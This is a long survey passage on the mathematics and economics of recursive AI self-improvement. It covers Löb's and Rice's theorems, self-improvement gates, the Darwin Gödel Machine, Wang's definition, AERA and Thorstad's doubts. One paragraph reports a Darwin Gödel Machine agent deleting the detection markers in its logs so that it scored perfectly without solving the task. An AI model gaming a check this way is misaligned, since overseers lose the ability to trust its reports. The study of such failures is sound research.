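This endorsement is limited to claims that something holds at every time step, where a program can check each step separately. One example is "The water is below 10 metres at every step", which a finite record would disprove if it were false. The restriction excludes claims like "Someone will press the button eventually", which no finite record could disprove. Promises of this kind lead to the procrastination paradox.

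Comparisons of utility can also take the required form if later rewards count for less. Suppose that no reward is above 1 and that each step counts half as much as the one before, starting with a weight of 1 for the present step. Rewards after the tenth future step then add less than 0.001 to the total. A claim about an infinite future becomes a series of claims about longer and longer finite periods, with a known limit on how much later rewards could add. This only works if a program can calculate the rewards, which requires its surroundings to follow computable rules.

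Fallenstein and Soares call these solutions partial. The agent has to change its formal system at every rewrite, although it would be more natural to keep a system that works. Their results cover modifications that leave most of the design intact, and they prove only that the successor is at least as good as a fallback, not that it is better at designing successors. The agent also needs an exact description of its surroundings. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't simply remove the obstacle, since a version of Löb's theorem applies to programs with limited memory and time.

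According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, but he did not show that such agents would approve their successors. The paper sketches some basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility. However, using probabilities doesn't rule out the opposite mistake. Paul Christiano and others designed a system that used them to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and Fallenstein found that it led to almost the same procrastination paradox.

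People trust their own future reasoning without proof, which is a reason to doubt that the obstacle matters in practice. Fallenstein and Soares answer that a self-improving AI would probably use formal logic whenever it needed very high confidence in some property of its successor's code. It would need such confidence if there were many rewrites. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, a million rewrites have a 63 percent chance of at least one such error. But an intelligence explosion of the kind Chalmers described might take only 50 generations, and the total risk at the same error rate would be 1 in 20,000.

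### Rice's theorem

Programs are limited in what they can determine about other programs, even when they don't have to produce proofs. H. G. Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless every program has that property or none does. For example, no program can always determine whether another will ever print the number 1. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 1,000 lines long, which another program can easily check.

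"Better than the present version" is a property of behaviour in this sense, as long as "better" depends only on what the programs do and some programs are better and others are not. There is therefore no general test for improvements. Schmidhuber argued in 2003 that this mattered little for his machine, because Rice's theorem covers programs with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine will deal with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

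*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) applies this kind of result to a loop in which an AI proposes updates to itself and an automatic gate accepts or rejects them. The gate could be a set of tests or another AI model, but it must always reach a decision. A gate is sound if it never accepts an update that isn't an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. The paper proves that no gate can be both for all possible programs.

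They use a very simple score. A program gets 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it gets 0. Let the present program score 0, and let the candidate be a program that does the following:

1. It runs the gate on the proposal to replace the present program with the candidate itself.
2. If the gate accepts, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects, it outputs 1.

If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is wrong either way. Kleene's theorem about programs that refer to their own text guarantees that someone can write such a candidate for any gate.

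It might be easier to find one improvement than to judge every candidate correctly. Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that can read the code of the program generating the candidates, and only has to return an improvement if the list contains one. This searcher also fails, because the generator can offer one candidate that outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 if not, and fill the rest of the list with copies of the present program.

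Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. Suppose a gate accepts every real improvement with probability at least two thirds, and everything else with probability at most one third. Another program could go through all possible coin tosses, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

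The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human reviewer, because they apply only to programs that always reach a decision. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop. However, if Chalmers is right that a computer could emulate a human brain, a program could include an emulation of the reviewer. The same construction would then defeat any reviewer who always gives a verdict.

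Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem. They add the explicit bad candidate, the result about searchers and an account of when certification is possible. They also provide versions of their three main theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

The impossibility does not refute Good's argument, because a self-improving system doesn't need to recognize every improvement. If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many. For example, if the present program runs forever without an output, replacing it with one that outputs 1 is an improvement. Proving this requires a proof that the present program never stops, and no sound formal system can prove that for every program that runs forever. The machine might still find enough other improvements to become much better,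 but the theorem doesn't show how many it would find.

### Where certification works

Certification becomes possible if the gate has a fixed budget. Suppose it considers at most 100 candidates, with a time limit for generating each one and a million steps for each to produce its answer. It can then run them all and accept one only if it scores higher than the present program within the step limit. This procedure always ends, and it finds a higher-scoring candidate if there is one among the 100 and the generator produces them all in time.

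The self-referential candidate is no longer a threat because it would have to run the whole search and then answer within a million steps, and the search alone takes longer than that. The budget can vary, as long as the gate can calculate it before starting.

The same approach works for agents that interact with their surroundings, but it requires stricter conditions: a fixed number of rounds, a finite set of actions and observations, and a limit on the agent's computing in each round. A program must also be able to calculate the rewards and the probabilities of what happens next as exact fractions. Chess against a known program would meet these conditions, but most work on AI would not. Moser and colleagues suggest that gates with more computing power than the proposer, or updates in a restricted programming language, might also allow some guarantees, but they leave open which restriction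 would give which guarantee.

These guarantees concern only the score within the time limit, which can be very different from what we care about. For example, in a simple case of the construction by Moser and colleagues, the true score is the number of tasks, out of six, that a program eventually gets right, but the gate counts only answers that arrive before a deadline.

| Version | Right before the deadline | Right but late | Wrong | Score at the gate | True score |
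|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast but gets another task wrong. All three updates meet the gate's standard, so it accepts them, but the true score falls by half. No program here refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. A test with a much later deadline would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger budget.

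### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, keeps the idea of a program that rewrites its own code but drops the proofs. The program is a coding agent made up of a language model and a scaffold of instructions, tools and memory. The agent can rewrite the scaffold, but the language model stays the same.

The process starts with one agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

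1. It selects a parent from the archive, with a preference for agents that have high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads records of tasks that the parent failed and proposes a change.
3. The parent writes this change into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The changes included better tools for editing files and ways to review several attempted solutions.

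The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents instead of only the best one, because a change that lowers the score at first may lead to a better agent later. A Gödel machine is supposed to handle such cases by proving that the eventual gain is worth the loss. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't prove this in advance, so it relies on later tests to show which agents in the archive lead to better ones.

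The researchers used coding tests because rewriting one's own harness is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself. To check this, they compared the full system with a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and the full system scored higher. This is some evidence of recursion in the strict sense, because the improved agents seem to have been better at making improvements. But the language model limits what any harness can achieve, and 80 rounds are too few to show whether the gains would fade.

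Because the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of proving that they help, there is no assurance that a change is an improvement beyond the tasks tested. Even as a measure of performance on similar tasks, a test score depends partly on luck. An agent that solves half of such tasks in the long run will often score three or four percentage points above or below 50% on a test of 200. The process also lacks anything like Schmidhuber's guarantee that switching now is better than waiting.

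Chen and colleagues rank the signals that self-improvement loops use, from formal proof checkers at the top to an AI's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that the higher a signal ranks, the stronger the self-improvement demonstrated with it. Coding tests rank in between. They are more reliable than self-assessment, but an agent can pass a test without doing what its designers intended.

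In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they had not used. They detected false claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score without solving the problem. A Gödel machine would have had to prove that this change was useful before making it, but the proof would have been easy if its utility axioms had defined success by the detector's results.

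## What is left of the idea once it is defined exactly?

Schmidhuber's theorem covers only Gödel machines, which are one particular design. In 2018 the computer scientist Wenyi Wang complained that Schmidhuber and a few others had written exact mathematics about recursive self-improvement, but mostly about how to build such systems, while many other studies "remain philosophical" or have no clear mathematical results. Wang wanted a definition that would cover a whole class of recursively self-improving systems, whatever their design.

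### Four programs

The definition needs a finite set of programs that can write other programs in the set, and a score for each program, with lower scores being better. The system then works as follows:

1. Start with any program in the set as the current program.
2. Let the current program write a program.
3. If the new program has a better score, make it the current program. Otherwise keep the old one.
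4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until some stopping condition holds.

This alone doesn't make the process recursive. If the score were the length of the program, the system would find shorter and shorter programs that might be no better at writing programs. Wang therefore chooses one program as the target and scores every other program by the expected number of steps from it to the target. A program with a good score tends to lead to the target quickly, either directly or through its successors.

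In Wang's example there are four programs, and Program 1 is the target. Each program has fixed chances of writing each of the four.

| Current program | Writes 1 | Writes 2 | Writes 3 | Writes 4 | Score (expected steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Program 2 | 75% | 0 | 25% | 0 | 4/3 |
| Program 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 8/3 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 58% | 0 | 42% | about 3.06 |

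Calculating the scores looks circular, because the scores determine which new programs the system accepts, and this in turn determines how many steps it needs. Wang avoids the circle by starting at the target and working outwards, much as a route planner finds the shortest way to a destination:

- Program 1 is the target, so its score is 0.
- Suppose at first that the system accepts only Program 1. From Program 2 it has a 75 percent chance at each step, so it needs 1/0.75 = 4/3 steps on average. From Program 3 it needs 4 steps, and from Program 4 it never gets there. Program 2 is the closest, so its score is 4/3.
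- The system now also accepts Program 2 as an improvement on Programs 3 and 4. From Program 3, it stays where it is half the time, reaches the target a quarter of the time, and moves to Program 2 a quarter of the time. If x is the expected number of steps, x = 1 + x/2 + (1/4)(4/3), which gives x = 8/3.
- From Program 4, the system waits 1/0.58 = 1.72 steps on average for Program 2, and then needs another 4/3. The total is about 3.06. Program 4 never writes Program 3, so this is its final score.

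With a different ranking, the system could get stuck before it reached the best program. Suppose we ranked the programs by a coding test, and the order from best to worst was 1, 4, 2, 3. Program 4 can write only Program 2 and itself. The system would reject Program 2 as worse, so once it reached Program 4 it would stay there. A third of runs that began with Program 3 would end this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps low-scoring agents in its archive because of this danger.

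### A search that starts from the answer

Wang tested the idea on sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. Each "program" was just a random list of probabilities, like a row of the table, with no code, and could write between 10 and 100 others. The starting program was instead equally likely to write any program in the set. The expected number of steps to the target grew roughly with the logarithm of the set's size, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. All 100 runs with the largest set reached the target.

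The apparently huge saving over random search, which would take about a million attempts, doesn't count the work of calculating the scores. Wang concedes that the simulation did this in advance, and that it takes longer than trying every program. By Wang's formula, calculating the scores for the largest set takes something like 80 million operations, while trying every program takes about a million checks. The calculation also begins with the target, so somebody must have found the best program before the search starts.

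The logarithm is probably more a property of random networks than of programs. If each program can write 55 others, the average in the simulation, then about 55 programs can write the target, about 55² can write one of those, and so on. After four rounds the count is about nine million, more than the whole set, so almost every program is only a few links from the target. Good's critics doubt that real programs are so well connected. It could easily be that only programs close to the best one can write it.

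Wang suggests that a practical system could instead judge programs by their performance on program design tasks. Wang leaves open what would happen if these scores were noisy or biased, but the coding test example shows that the question matters.

The set is finite and has a best program, so the process can converge but can't grow without limit. A set of a million programs allows at most 999,999 improvements, and the score can't fall below 0. This doesn't settle whether an explosion in Chalmers's more moderate sense is possible, because the programs that fit on a given computer are also finite in number, and one of them might be a superintelligence. But Wang's score wouldn't show that, because the target gets a 0 whether it is a superintelligence or a program for sorting addresses.

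The definition keeps the loop from Good's argument, in which each program produces a better producer of programs. It drops his inference from intelligence to design ability, since it ranks programs by what they lead to, without reference to intelligence. It also leaves out time, so a step could take a second or a century. Even the loop is incomplete at the end, because the best program in Wang's sense might be hopeless at designing programs. If we changed the first row of the table so that Program 1 always wrote Program 4, none of the scores would change.

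### Were the earlier works philosophical?

Wang cites two examples of work that is philosophical or lacks clear mathematics, without explaining what is wrong with either. One is *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), a book chapter by the logician John Myhill. "Philosophical" would be a strange word for its subject, because self-reproduction is a part of the field that has an exact theory. Zhang and colleagues describe von Neumann's construction, which has three working parts and a blueprint:

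- A constructor can build any machine from its blueprint.
- A copier can duplicate any blueprint without interpreting it.
- A controller tells the other two what to do.

The blueprint describes the constructor, the copier and the controller. The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint and has the constructor build a new machine from one of them. It then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases the machine. Because the machine uses the same text once as instructions and once as something to copy, the blueprint doesn't have to contain a blueprint of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

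If the machine has a fourth part that does something else, such as collecting fuel, its offspring inherit that too. A random error in the blueprint for the constructor, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring sterile, but an error in the blueprint for the fourth part can produce a working machine with a new ability that it passes on to its own offspring. Natural selection could then make such machines better over many generations. The construction explains how improvements could be passed on, but their frequency and size would depend on the errors and the surroundings.

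Wang's other example is a report on a system that had been built. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which has Schmidhuber among its 13 authors, describes AERA, an architecture for systems that might one day control robots, cars or power grids in surroundings their designers can't fully predict. Such a system starts with a small "seed" of code. As it runs, it keeps adding components, some of them learned from experience, and deleting ones that perform badly. A prototype learned by observation to hold a spoken dialogue with people in real time.

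Nivel and colleagues call their system's self-improvement "bounded" in three respects. The system has to serve the mission it was given. It has limited computing power, memory, time and knowledge, so they expect its best effort rather than optimal behaviour. And it can't rewrite certain parts of itself, especially the part that manages its motivations, because doing so might let it escape its designers' constraints.

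AERA is engineering rather than philosophy, but the complaint that it lacks mathematics is fairer. The requirements for the architecture are stated in words, for example that the system must be able to model itself, and they include no measure of how good the system is at improving. Learning to hold a dialogue is self-improvement, but it is recursive only if the system also gets better at learning. CADIA's *Welcome to AERA*, an undated page from the Reykjavik laboratory behind the project, describes the architecture as a system under development.

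AERA has little of Good's argument about ever better designers. However, Nivel and colleagues tried to build control into the architecture, which corresponds to Good's condition that the machine must be docile.

### Machines that cannot create a higher kind of machine

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue against an intelligence explosion. His argument, as Chalmers reports it, relies on the fact that no ordinary computer can solve certain problems, whatever its speed or memory. One is the halting problem, which is to determine for any given program whether it will ever stop. A "super-Turing" machine could solve such problems. Bringsjord argues that an ordinary computer can never create a super-Turing machine, so a line of machines that starts with ordinary AI will only ever contain ordinary computers and will never reach superintelligence.

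Chalmers's best reply is that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If people are in the ordinary class, so are mice, apes and Einstein, yet they differ enormously in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of the class, so there may be plenty of room above us for both AI+ and AI++.

Chalmers also questions the claim that an ordinary computer cannot create a super-Turing machine. The theory of computation rules this out for a computer that has only its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains physical processes that no computer can simulate, an ordinary computer that controlled laboratory equipment might be able to assemble a machine that uses them.

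Bringsjord also argues that people are super-Turing and AI is not, so AI can't even reach the human level. Chalmers sees little reason to believe that people are super-Turing. If they are, his reply to Penrose applies too, since engineers could use the same natural processes in a machine.

Lu's *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves a general version of the claim that self-improvement can't lead to a higher class, but draws a much more modest conclusion from it. Lu considers tasks made up of yes-or-no questions about numbers, such as whether a number is prime. Let A be an outside source of answers that an agent can consult, such as a database. Then C(A) is the class of all tasks that some program with access to A could always answer correctly, given no limit on time or memory.

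Lu's theorem is that an agent with access to A can't become able to perform tasks outside C(A) by rewriting itself, even if it rewrites the procedure by which it makes improvements. The proof is that a single fixed program can simulate the agent step by step, including every rewrite, and give whatever answer the agent would give. If the agent and its successors can perform a task, so can the fixed program, which means the task was already in C(A). So no such agent can solve the halting problem for programs with access to A.

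The theorem allows an agent to improve a great deal within the class. For example, it could store the answers to more and more questions and so respond to them instantly. Lu explicitly doesn't claim that the theorem limits how much or how fast an agent can improve in practice.

An agent can get beyond C(A) only with a new source of answers, and Lu shows that even then it can do no more than a program with access to both sources. This fits both sides of the earlier dispute, because Bringsjord is right about a machine that can consult only its own code, while Chalmers's machine in the laboratory has an additional source. A finite set of training data doesn't count as a new source, because a programmer could copy it into the original program.

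An agent can be in a higher class without being more intelligent. A very simple program that forwards every question to a super-Turing machine is in a higher class than the best program that runs alone. No finite test could reveal that an agent had risen to a higher class, because an ordinary program could contain a table of all the answers given in the test.

Lu's formalism allows a sequence of machines as long and as impressive as any Good imagined. But it compares machines only by class, and the thousandth machine is in the same class as the first. The theorem is therefore not evidence for or against an explosion.

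### When the teacher can leave

Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, which implies that the machine can eventually do without people. For a small version of this situation, Lu has an exact result about when an agent can be sure it no longer needs the teacher it has been learning from.

In one example, the agent has to learn a rule about the last three binary digits of a number. The rule picks out some of these digits and answers yes if an odd number of them are 1. Since each digit is either picked or not, there are eight possible rules. Suppose the right one picks the last two digits, and the agent asks about 3, 5 and 6:

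| Number | Binary digits | Rule that picks the last two digits | Rule that picks only the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | no | no |
| 5 | 101 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 110 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 001 | yes | no |

After three correct answers from the teacher, the agent still can't tell which of the two rules is right. The question about 6 was wasted, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determine the answer for 6. If the agent asks about 1 instead, only one rule is left and the agent no longer needs the teacher. Lu proves that, for rules of this kind, an agent can always avoid wasted questions and finish with the smallest number of questions guaranteed to be enough. The agent may rewrite its own method of choosing questions as it learns, as long as a fixed check rejects useless questions.

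The guarantee depends on knowing in advance that there are only eight possible rules. If the candidates are arbitrary programs, the agent needs a finite list of test questions that would expose any difference between them, and Lu proves that no general procedure can always supply one. Suppose one program always answers no, and the other, given a number n, answers yes exactly when a certain computation stops within n steps. If we had an adequate list of tests for these two programs, we could run both programs on it to find out whether the computation ever stops. A procedure that always produced such lists would therefore solve the halting problem.

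Lu also tested whether an agent benefits from revising its own plan for asking questions. The tasks had 12 digits instead of three, and the most common kind of question changed halfway through. After the change, an agent that kept revising its plan could be certain of about 50 percent of the answers, averaged over the time before it finished learning, compared with 9 percent under the original plan. But a simple standard rule, which always chose the question that settled the most cases in the current sample, reached 53 percent and needed to examine far fewer examples. The agent's method of revising its plan never changed, so this was self-improvement but not RSI.

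### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues try to turn von Neumann's remark about a critical size into a theory of self-improving AI. They first claim informally that a system trying to improve itself accumulates errors and stagnates or gets worse if its self-knowledge is below a critical level, but gains ability with every round if it is above that level. If true, this would come close to a law of intelligence explosions.

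Their formal version is about programs that consist of a body, which does the work, and a description from which the program can reconstruct its own full text. Such a program is introspective if it does the following:

1. It reads its own text.
2. It simulates itself for a limited number of steps.
3. An evaluator judges the record of the simulation.
4. A modifier uses the verdict to write the text of a successor, which then runs in its place.

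The "introspection threshold conjecture" is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with a program of this kind. Zhang and colleagues add that this doesn't guarantee better performance. The formal claim is about modification, including changes for the worse, whereas the informal claim was about improvement.

A program can also easily cross the threshold, as they define it, without ever improving. For example, an introspective program whose modifier always returns the text unchanged meets the definition. It reads, simulates and evaluates itself, then produces an exact copy of itself, and this repeats forever.

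The same program, which copies itself, is a problem for the main theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which says that an introspective program can reach any program text in a finite number of steps. By their definition, a program's modifier and evaluator determine its successor, so each program has only one line of descendants, and the program that copies itself never reaches any other text. In the proof, Zhang and colleagues choose the modifiers. One modifier goes through all possible texts in order, storing each as data until the desired text comes up, and another then outputs that text. This shows that for any text, some modifier leads to it, but not that a given program would reach it. The evaluator in the proof accepts everything, so none of the steps has to be an improvement.

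The introspective structure is necessary, according to a second theorem whose proof is more convincing. Suppose a program can make any change we like to its own text without outside help. Leaving the text as it is counts as one of these changes, so the program must be able to write out its entire text. A finite text can't contain a complete copy of itself as one of its parts, so the program has to generate the text from a shorter description.

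However, the theorem applies only to programs that can make every possible change to themselves and that get no access to their own text from outside. A system can improve itself without meeting either condition. It only has to find some good changes, and an AI agent can read its own code from a disk. Good's machines wouldn't have to read themselves, since they design other machines. In the debate on Chalmers's article, Igor Aleksander had claimed that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answered that people might copy a brain without understanding it, and that machine learning or artificial evolution might produce intelligence by a route quite different from ours.

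Zhang and colleagues judge that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". The models have some knowledge of their own abilities, but there is no established evidence that they can read or control their own weights, the numbers learned in training. In one study that Zhang and colleagues cite, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, but another study, of 21 models, found no sign of such privileged access. If improvement doesn't require introspection, though, this evidence has little bearing on whether an explosion is possible.

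Zhang and colleagues, like Moser and colleagues, use Rice's theorem to rule out a general test for improvements. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the general use of the theorem for traits of machines such as being intelligent, contained or moral. It applies to Zhang and colleagues' result because they assume that a program's value depends only on the answers it gives. A program that takes a century to answer is then worth as much as one that gives the same answers in a second, so a speed explosion would not count as an improvement.

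Their formalism bears on Good's condition that the machine be docile. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no safety rule written into a program's own text is secure, because some series of modifications would remove it, and that only a barrier outside the program can protect it. This would be a problem for the designers of AERA, who relied on parts of the system that it can't rewrite. But the conclusion rests on the theorem that an introspective program can reach any text, so it shares that theorem's weakness. In their model, a modifier that never changes either the rule or itself will preserve the rule in every descendant. The designer would then have to find a modifier that leaves both alone and still produces much better programs, and the model has no measure of how much better a program is.

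## Does improvement get harder faster than the improvers get better?

Every version of the argument depends on how quickly improvements to AI get harder to find, which is a question of fact that no definition or theorem can settle. Chalmers's proportionality thesis implies that designers always keep up with the difficulty, which Bostrom calls "recalcitrance". In Jones's equation, AI researchers produce an explosion only if their extra labour speeds up progress more than rising difficulty slows it.

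In 2024 (online) and 2025 (in print), Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, published a detailed case for doubting the intelligence explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come close to the human level, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow.

### Five reasons for doubt

As Thorstad states the hypothesis, the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's future. He points out that ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years.

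The growth also has to last. Thorstad's warning example is world population, which a famous model from 1960 had reaching infinity by 2026.

His first reason for doubt is the burden of proof. Extraordinary claims, by which he means claims with a low prior probability, require extraordinary evidence, and a few suggestive considerations are not enough. This is fair, but it is not evidence about AI, and people who think feedback loops naturally speed up will start from a higher probability.

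Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the easy catches come first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but in the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad doesn't expect AI researchers to escape this, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not from whoever works on it. He allows that it may matter little for the first few steps beyond current knowledge, but he is concerned that even a small rate of decline adds up over many cycles.

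Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks limit improvement. If engineers could make nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but could not speed up the remaining tenth, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

He also expects physical limits to slow growth. Packing more transistors onto a chip makes it harder to cool, and the best transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Such limits guarantee that growth will end, but they don't show whether it will end just above the human level or far beyond it.

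Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. If he is right, exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power.

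This last argument depends on the scale, as the case of chess ratings showed. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure on which performance has grown exponentially. They could take the exponential of one of his measures, but they would then have to explain why the new scale is the right one for an argument about designing machines, just as Thorstad has to explain why the linear scale is.

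Thorstad claims only that defenders of an explosion have to overcome these reasons, not that the reasons make an explosion impossible. He thinks Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person fails to overcome them. The comparison is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that high returns would continue. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

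Thorstad examines five reasons Bostrom gives for expecting low recalcitrance. Three of them describe plausible improvements: simplifying the first brain emulation, training on more data and buying more hardware. He sees no reason to think that any of these would lead to superintelligence. Humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, for example, and it "has only taken us so far". The other two, a single brilliant software insight and a switch to general reasoning, seem to him to restate the hope of an explosion without evidence. Thorstad also thinks Bostrom misreads history when he appeals to Moore's law.

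### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the standard evidence on Moore's law, found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the industry was falling by about 6.8 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Chips kept improving at the same rate because the number of researchers rose as fast as their productivity fell. They also found rising research effort and falling productivity in a broad range of industries, products and firms.

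This need not mean that self-improvement fades, because the supply of research effort also grows in an improvement loop. We have to compare the extra effort each improvement requires with the extra effort it makes available.

For chips, the comparison is surprisingly favourable to an explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. By the time chips were a thousand times as dense, the industry needed about four times as many researchers to keep up the pace. If the chips had been doing the research, and the amount of research had grown in proportion to their density, it would have grown a thousandfold, and progress would have sped up greatly.

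This is not a forecast, because chips can't do research by themselves. The 18-fold figure shows that ideas about chips became harder to find, but not that the difficulty grew faster than an improvement loop could have supplied researchers.

Bostrom assumed that research effort had been constant while computers improved exponentially. Thorstad is right that effort rose, but he infers from this that the recalcitrance of hardware was rising too. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, not for one more doubling. In the figures above, research effort rose 18-fold while the density added each year rose about three-millionfold, so the effort per unit of density fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Once the rise in effort is included, recalcitrance falls a little less steeply than Bostrom assumed, and his equation still leads to a singularity.

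Thorstad's objection therefore depends on his other point, that intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to hardware. If each doubling of transistor density adds the same amount of intelligence, the effort per unit of intelligence rose 18-fold, so recalcitrance rose. The same history supports either side, depending on how intelligence relates to transistor density.

### How many researchers is a copy worth?

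Philosophers have replied to Thorstad and other critics mainly by defending a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity* defines the hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This doesn't require hyperbolic growth. In its abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that recursive self-improvement could still change AI capabilities enough in a short time to matter for safety. Thorstad's arguments are much weaker against this version, since a bottleneck that rules out a singularity could still allow a large speedup.

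*Rebooting the singularity* also includes a mathematical model, which assumes by default that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that two copies of an AI system are not like two human researchers, who bring different ideas and training. A co-author replied with the example of Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory, arguing that a company that keeps hiring engineers has to accept less able ones, while every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can learn new things afterwards. The critic agreed about the first few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by copies of Ava to become a "groupthink factory", with the same blind spots everywhere.

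Both are probably right over some range, and it matters where one range gives way to the other. The illustrative values used earlier for Jones's equation set λ, the returns to extra labour, at 0.7 and β, the rise in difficulty, at 0.5. With these values, if doubling the computing power doubles the number of effective researchers, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is singular. If it raises that number by only about 62 percent, the exponent is 0.99 and there is no explosion. Data on human laboratories can't show which is closer to the truth, because no laboratory has employed many copies of the same researcher.

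### Spending and test scores

Comparing spending with progress is a simple way to look for diminishing returns in AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement should take less effort than the last.

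The gains had to shrink, however, because no system can score more than 100 percent. Going from 44 to 60.1 percent removes 29 percent of a system's errors, and going from 88 to 91.6 percent removes 30 percent. The first gain is more than four times as large in percentage points, but the two could represent the same progress.

El Louadi also presents a curve of AI performance from 2012 to 2025 that shows no sudden acceleration. He calculated it from the growth of training compute and a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors decrease as its training compute increases. A curve calculated this way is smooth whatever happened in the laboratories. His observation that people, not AI models, invented the major new architectures of those years is better supported.

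### A first estimate for AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the loop more directly. They ask whether AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed, which they call a "self-sustaining acceleration". In the version of their model that they compare with data, the answer depends on three numbers multiplied together:

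- The return to research. If research effort rises by 1 percent, by how many percent does the efficiency of AI algorithms eventually rise? Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given capability.
- The response of capabilities. If efficiency rises by 1 percent, how much more capable do the models become?
- The response of research effort. If models become more capable, how much more research gets done?

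The loop keeps accelerating if the product is greater than 1. Each improvement then eventually leads to a larger one, as in Yudkowsky's example of a nuclear pile with k above 1.

They use 1 for the first number because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. At that value, human researchers alone would not sustain an acceleration. The chip data imply a much higher figure, about 5. They base the second number on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. A regression of index scores on training compute suggests that a 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5.

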